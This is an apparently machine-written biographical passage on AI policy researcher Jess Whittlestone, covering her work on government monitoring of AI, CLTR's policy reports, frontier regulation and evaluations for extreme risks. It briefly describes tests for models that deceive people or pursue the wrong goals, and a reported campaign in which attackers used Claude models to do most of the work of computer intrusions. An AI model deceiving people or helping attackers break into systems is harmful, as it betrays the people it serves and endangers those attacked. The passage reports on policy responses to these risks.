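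The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Participants in every group thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

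One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one chosen at random, the ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. The drop was therefore probably due to chance, but the paper's title is firmer than its evidence. Hoes was more careful in a statement from the University of Zurich, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

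The experiments also can't settle the question for governments. A participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a ministry has to divide a fixed staff among them, and five headlines are a much weaker influence than years of lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on funding and regulation. Present harms don't seem to have lost attention in the press, at least. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that coverage concentrated more than research did on tangible harms to society, such as misinformation and misuse.

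The UK government's AI Safety Institute had given part of its attention to misinformation and bias, as Meyer (2025) reported. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, which would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Its priorities now included chemical and biological weapons, but also fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which are present harms. Ministers had chosen crime and security over bias, a choice that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" describe poorly. The critics are right that one concern can push another out of an institution, but this case doesn't show that talk of extinction was the cause.

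### Research plans in 2021

In the CSER interview of April 2021, Whittlestone described three strands of research that fit the gap she and Prunkl had identified.

Whittlestone's most developed work in this period was about extreme risks from AI short of superintelligence (intelligence well beyond that of humans). Most long-term worries about AI concerned a loss of control to machines at least as intelligent as people. Whittlestone thought this risk was worth preparing for, but that focusing on it was too narrow. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) describes five areas in which AI could bring about lasting change, potentially good or bad: science, cooperation, power, values, and epistemics (how people come to know things). The list helps researchers choose questions, but it gives governments little idea of which area should come first.

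In her second strand of work, Whittlestone looked five to ten years ahead. She wanted to work out what products might come from techniques that were already receiving a lot of research attention. She hoped to find a "sweet spot" of developments close enough to foresee but far enough away to prepare for. One of her two examples was generative models, which produce text and images. She had picked the right technology, but ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, less than two years after the interview, which left much less time to prepare than she had planned for.

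The third and least developed strand was public participation. Most work on the future of AI collected expert predictions, but Whittlestone objected that people shape the future by what they do now. She wanted a much wider range of people to help imagine which futures they would and would not welcome.

Others have since tried this on a small scale. ai@cam's *AI Public Dialogues* describes workshops in Liverpool and Cambridge in September 2024, where 40 members of the public discussed AI in public services. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) reports on three workshops where participants told stories and built rough prototypes of future AI agents. The organisers found it hard to keep the public involved, to find a shared language for experts and lay people, and to turn speculative ideas into systems that could be built. The last difficulty is serious for Whittlestone's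 plan, which will have no effect unless someone with power can act on the shared vision.

Whittlestone also worked with Carla Zoe Cremer to develop a method for identifying early warning signs of transformative progress in AI. They called these signs "canaries", after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. An early version of this work won a best paper award at a workshop in 2020.

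### Government monitoring of AI

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, published in August 2021, Whittlestone and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic proposed that governments monitor the technology themselves. That year, Whittlestone also contributed to *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks.

Whittlestone and Clark started from the fact that companies knew far more about AI than the governments trying to regulate it. Facial recognition, deepfakes and biased software had surprised officials, although researchers had been working on the underlying technology in public for years. Governments mainly called in experts when a problem arose, which was too slow.

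Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something at one moment, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement so that officials notice changes. Some of this monitoring would cover AI systems already in use. In 2018 the Gender Shades project showed that commercial computer vision systems performed unevenly for people of different genders and skin types, and in 2019 the American standards institute NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found similar disparities. Both were occasional audits, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continually because companies keep updating their products.

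The rest would follow research before it reached the market. Officials could count publications, track scores on standard tests, and estimate how much computing power and data developers were using. They would often learn more by comparing measures than from any single one. If image recognition systems improved quickly on a standard set of photographs but slowly on deliberately difficult ones, officials would know that performance was improving faster than reliability.

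Whittlestone and Clark thought that governments should set the aims and keep the core data, and pay universities or companies for some of the technical work. If industry controlled the standards, it could end up assessing its own work. They suggested starting with small pilot projects, such as finding out who is missing from AI datasets or recording cases of harm across a country. Each pilot should answer a question that policymakers had, because the most likely failure was a measurement body that nobody in government used.

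They also predicted that if governments ignored their advice, harmful products would appear that officials could not deal with, laws would be rushed through after nasty surprises, and private measurement schemes would serve commercial interests. These predictions are plausible but hard to score, since they have no probabilities and no date beyond "the coming years", both of which Whittlestone had been recommending for forecasts in 2017.

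Governments have since taken up part of the proposal. Ministers told Parliament in February 2025 that the AI Security Institute would take a leading role in testing AI models "wherever they come from" (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2025). Whittlestone and Clark wanted this kind of public expertise, although their paper may not have brought it about. The institute's remit is narrower than their plan, which gave bias as a leading example of what to measure.

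The proposal on access is now out of date. Whittlestone and Clark said that governments should analyse what any ordinary customer could buy and should not seek privileged access to companies' internal information. This made the plan easier for companies to accept, but it leaves officials unable to see models before release. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. It calls for companies to report their models' capabilities, their safety incidents and their stocks of hardware, and for legal protection for employees who speak out. It also notes that standard tests often miss important capabilities, so governments could collect everything Whittlestone and Clark asked for and still miss them.

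## The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, 2022 to 2026

Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, who had both worked in the British government, founded CLTR in 2020, according to TIME. The think tank advises on AI, biosecurity and how governments manage risk in general. Whittlestone first worked with CLTR while at Cambridge, on a report it published in June 2021.

### *Future Proof* and the move to CLTR

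Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther argued in *Future Proof* (2021) that Britain should use the lessons of Covid-19 to prepare for something worse. They defined extreme risks as high-impact threats with a global reach, from disasters that might kill a tenth of humanity to human extinction. They focused on AI and biosecurity because policymakers already paid more attention to climate change and nuclear weapons. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) called the report required reading for leaders around the world.

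Whittlestone contributed to the AI chapter with Jade Leung of OpenAI and Markus Anderljung of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They divided the risks into misuse, accidents, and structural risks, in which widespread use of AI changes a society's institutions and incentives. They thought, as Whittlestone and Prunkl had a year earlier, that existing AI could contribute to extreme harm, for example by concentrating power in a few companies and states.

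Three of their five recommendations included a cost. The government should track progress in AI (£600,000 a year), bring in technical experts (£1.5 million) and stress-test its computer and AI systems throughout their lives (£200,000). Together these would cost £2.3 million a year, while Ord and colleagues put the cost of Covid-19 to Britain at over £300 billion in 2020 alone. On those figures, the three measures would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of a disaster that expensive by about one in 130,000. But nobody can measure so small a change, and the same arithmetic would justify almost any cheap precaution.

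The other two recommendations don't depend on such sums. One was to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, where it would make an accidental launch more likely without bringing comparable benefits. The other was to change the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The ministry counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no weapon under development could do, so its definition covered none of the weapons that other governments were discussing.

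The Centre for Long-Term Resilience announced Whittlestone's appointment as Head of AI Policy on 17 December 2021, and she started in March 2022. She was one of its first two hires. Her job was to develop its main recommendations on AI and advocate for them to senior policymakers.

### Advice to ministers and Parliament

In July 2022 the government proposed to leave AI largely to existing regulators, each in its own sector. Whittlestone broadly agreed, because the danger of an AI system depends heavily on where people use it. But in *Response to "Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI"*, she warned that some harms would fall into gaps between regulators, and gave the example of AI applied to scientific research that could also serve military or criminal ends. She also doubted that regulators had enough expertise, or that they could keep up with increasingly general-purpose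 systems. She wanted other bodies with a clear mandate to find and fill these gaps, and a central body to monitor progress in AI.

The March 2023 white paper kept the sector-by-sector approach but promised central functions to monitor risks, watch for new developments and look for gaps. This was close to what she had asked for, though her response was one of many and may not have been the cause. CLTR welcomed the plan. In its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, it also warned that parts of the paper could quickly become outdated, and asked for technical standards for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers use to build many different products.

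Whittlestone also gave written evidence to a House of Commons inquiry with Richard Moulange, a doctoral student at Cambridge. According to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, they recommended supporting regulators with a wider set of institutions, cooperating internationally on shared risks, and considering rules that would apply across sectors and anticipate new capabilities.

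The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) cited them in one of its 124 paragraphs. That paragraph lists security threats they had suggested: new biological or chemical weapons, unintended military escalation, and weaker nuclear deterrence. The committee called for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill", a firmer position than their request to consider more regulation. It argued mainly that Britain would otherwise have to live with rules made in Brussels and Washington, so its support for legislation is little evidence that Whittlestone had persuaded it on extreme risks. The King's Speech that November did not include an AI bill.

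### The 2023 briefing

In August 2023, Whittlestone helped to set out a much fuller programme in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023). She and four co-authors wrote the report for CLTR and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

They argued that governments should deal with a risk at the stage where it first arises. If a general-purpose model could explain how to make a nerve agent, the regulators of health, finance and education would each face the problem when companies in their sectors adopted the model, but none of them could retrain it. The briefing therefore combines three stages in the life of an AI system with three policy goals. The table gives one risk for each stage and one measure for each goal.

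| Stage | Example of a risk | Make AI visible to government | Promote good practice | Create incentives and enforce rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design, training and testing | Dangerous capabilities | Developers report on their models | Standards for safety tests | Registration or licensing of developers |
| Deployment and use | Accidents and misuse | Shared records of incidents | Checks before release and monitoring afterwards | "Red lines" for some uses |
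| Longer-term spread through society | Concentration of wealth and power | Measurement of jobs lost to AI | Watermarks on AI-made content | Public computing resources |

Under model reporting, developers would tell the government what each model was for, how much computing power and what data they had used to train it, and how it had performed in tests. Officials would keep the answers in a central register. In their 2021 monitoring proposal, Whittlestone and Clark had advised governments not to seek privileged access to companies' internal information, but two years later, after ChatGPT's release, Whittlestone was asking for some of that information. CLTR suggested starting with a voluntary pilot. Janjeva and colleagues thought registration could prepare the way for licensing, which might take many years to set up.

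The red lines concerned autonomous agents, systems that generate and carry out their own sequence of tasks until they reach a goal. Janjeva and colleagues wanted the government to rule out such agents in parts of critical infrastructure and to explain why people had to stay in control of functions such as the power supply and the nuclear deterrent. They also suggested that some systems should never take an irreversible action without direct human authorisation. This rule seems easier to maintain as agents improve, because it depends on how serious an error would be rather than how often the agent makes one.

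The briefing describes 25 measures and condenses them into nine main recommendations. Unlike *Future Proof*, it does not estimate the cost of any of them, and Janjeva and colleagues chose not to quantify or compare the risks. A minister with money for two or three measures would have learned from the briefing where each one fits, but not which ones to fund.

### Frontier models and tests for danger

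Whittlestone also co-authored two papers in 2023 that dealt only with the most capable models. *Frontier AI Regulation*, led by Anderljung, and *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, led by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind, each had more than twenty authors. Some worked for AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anderljung and colleagues stated that listed authors did not necessarily agree with every claim, so neither paper is a reliable guide to her detailed views.

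Anderljung and colleagues focused on models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They gave three reasons why these models would be hard to regulate as ordinary products. Dangerous capabilities can emerge without the developer expecting them. Once a model is in use, nobody can reliably prevent misuse. A model can also spread beyond its developer's control if someone steals it or the developer releases it openly.

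They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a way to enforce compliance, possibly licensing. At a minimum, developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, and use the results to decide whether to release it. After release, they would keep watching for new dangers. Companies could begin voluntarily, but Anderljung and colleagues did not think self-regulation would be enough.

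Those rules depend on being able to tell whether a model is dangerous, which was the subject of the other paper. Shevlane and colleagues proposed two kinds of test. One looks for capabilities that could cause extreme harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks, deceiving people or helping to acquire weapons. The other checks whether the model is inclined to use its capabilities harmfully. As a rule of thumb, they would treat a model as highly dangerous if it could cause extreme harm, supposing a malicious user controlled it or it pursued the wrong goals itself. A model that could break into a power station's computers would therefore count as dangerous even if it seemed well behaved. Before releasing it, its developer would need strong protection against misuse and good evidence that the model would behave well.

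This caution is sensible, because one hostile user is enough to do the damage. But a test can only show that a capability is present. If testers find nothing, the model may be safe, or they may not have found the right prompt or given the model the right tools. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that such tests would miss some dangers and that developers might come to trust the tests too much.

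### Would the rules protect large companies?

Critics object that rules like these would entrench the largest AI companies. If the required tests and paperwork cost £5 million per model, a company that spends £500 million on training would pay an extra 1%, while a newcomer that spends £10 million would pay an extra 50%. Large companies can also afford to help write the rules, and some of their staff helped write these two papers. The House of Lords (2024) report on large language models examined conflicts of interest and this danger of "regulatory capture".

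The usual reply is that the rules would cover only frontier models, which few companies can afford to build. They probably wouldn't apply to the newcomer in the example. Large companies also dominate without regulation. Janjeva and colleagues described a cycle in which rich companies buy computing power and build better models, which attract users whose data improve the models further. They recommended public computing resources partly to weaken this cycle.

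The reply works as long as the threshold stays near the frontier, but a fixed threshold will cover more companies as training becomes cheaper. The reply is also less convincing for models that developers release openly. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee noted that keeping code private may concentrate market power but make it easier to regulate harms. Even a justified rule against releasing dangerous models openly would favour companies that sell access to private ones. The briefing's proposal to exempt AI companies from some competition law could have the same effect. Janjeva and colleagues wanted the companies to be able to cooperate on safety, but without close supervision they could cooperate on much else.

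The objection is therefore a good reason to be careful about who sets the threshold and runs the tests, but a weaker reason to have no rules. Without rules, the companies would keep their advantage and nobody outside them would know what their models could do.

### The 2023 interview with TIME

In September 2023 TIME included Whittlestone in its list of the hundred most influential people in AI. She was concerned that many people working on AI safety had conflicts of interest because they worked in the industry. She hoped to be someone who took extreme risks seriously without such a conflict.

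TIME reported that Whittlestone had worked with prominent AI companies on safety policy, and she had written with their employees. When *Future Proof* appeared, Leung was an adviser at OpenAI and a member of CLTR's board. By May 2024, CLTR's team page no longer listed Leung on the board. Whittlestone was independent in that no AI company employed her, which left her freer than many of her co-authors to criticise the industry in public.

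She used that freedom in the interview to say that AI companies kept promising large benefits for society "just around the corner" if governments let them press on, and that she was "somewhat skeptical of that". Some benefits had already arrived. That August, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had reported that AI was helping in medicine, citing a company whose algorithm looked for signs of prostate cancer in scans. In 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on an AI system that predicts protein structures.

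These examples count against general doubt about the benefits, at least in medicine and science. But Whittlestone also objected to using promised benefits as an argument for letting companies continue. The examples don't show that closer oversight would have prevented these successes.

In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from several AI companies. Whittlestone called these a good starting point but wanted Britain's upcoming summit to move towards "meaningful accountability" and away from "pinky promises from companies". Governments have since gone further, but unevenly. The European Union's AI Act has placed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. In the United States, a presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to new models. But that same month the Commerce Department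 used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. This power is much stronger than a voluntary commitment, but officials use it without published rules, so it does not provide the accountability she had asked for.

Whittlestone had mostly worked on extreme risks, but she was now also "almost worrying" that attention to them had gone too far in British policy. She thought that officials were neglecting more diffuse harms, such as inequality, disinformation, damage to democracy and the concentration of power. These are harder to regulate because they can come from thousands of lawful uses of AI, and a safety test on one model would not detect them. The August briefing had included them in its third stage, but several of the measures there, such as tracking job losses and public attitudes, would only help the government to detect these harms.

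CLTR has since started working on the subject. Longterm Wiki's copy of its AI page lists "chronic and societal AI risks" among its areas of work, along with frontier regulation and the misuse of open models.

### Senior adviser and the 2025 article

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) still listed Whittlestone as Head of AI Policy on its *Our Team* page in May 2024. By November 2025 she was "senior advisor for AI Policy", according to a note below an article she wrote for Transformer, a publication about AI and politics. GovAI, a research organisation where she is an affiliate, also lists her as a senior adviser, and its *Hamish Hobbs* page lists Hobbs as CLTR's Director of AI Policy. Several profiles, including GovAI's separate page about her and one at the Center for a New American Security, still list her as Head and are presumably out of date. None of these pages gives a date or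 a reason for the change.

In the article, Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, began from a loss of political support. Britain had hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023. By early 2025 the series had become the "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where the American vice president, JD Vance, announced that he was not there to talk about AI safety. She suggested three ways to continue:

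- **Raise interest.** Make better arguments to politicians, or to the public so that voters put pressure on them.
- **Work with the interest there is.** Propose policies that reduce AI risks and also serve aims that governments already have.
- **Prepare for interest to return.** Draft rules that are politically impossible now, so that they are ready after an alarming incident or a sudden advance.

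She recommended pursuing all three, with different organisations sharing the work. The first assumes that people would care more if they knew more, which she considered reasonable but limited. A minister may understand the risk and still put economic growth first.

The third addresses a danger she and Clark predicted in 2021, that governments would rush through laws after nasty surprises. A draft prepared in calmer times should be better than one written in a week. But nobody knows which surprise will come, and a plan for engineered viruses may be little use after a financial crash.

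Most of the article's practical advice comes under the second approach. Whittlestone insisted that the other benefits had to be genuine, and that campaigners should not promote safety policies under false pretences. She gave three examples.

One was to support technologies that protect against AI's dangers, such as AI that speeds up vaccine development, which would help against viruses designed with AI. This should appeal to governments that want growth and innovation. But Janjeva and colleagues had warned in 2023 that drug-discovery models could also design toxins, so some of the research might add to the danger it was meant to reduce. It would need safeguards that a government uninterested in safety is likely to neglect.

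Another was to improve governments' ability to track what AI can do, through bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. This builds on her 2021 monitoring proposal, adding the arguments that the same information helps officials spot useful applications and defend the country against foreign threats. It is probably the easiest of the three to win support for, but it would not oblige anyone to act on the dangers they learned about.

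The last was to prepare for a crisis. Whittaker noted in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that CLTR had published a report that September on Britain's readiness for AI security incidents. Whittlestone warned, as an example, that AI could make cyberattacks on critical national infrastructure much more frequent and more severe. She thought governments should prepare for such threats "even in the next year".

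In the month her article appeared, Anthropic disclosed that attackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude models to try to break into about thirty companies and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, mostly with hacking tools that were already freely available.

One campaign can't show that attacks had become more frequent, and the attackers were spying, not damaging infrastructure. But if AI can do most of an attacker's work, the same number of people can attack many more targets, which makes Whittlestone's warning plausible. She added that preparing for such incidents would help governments notice early signs of more extreme threats. Even a government that dismisses those threats has reason to improve its ordinary computer security.
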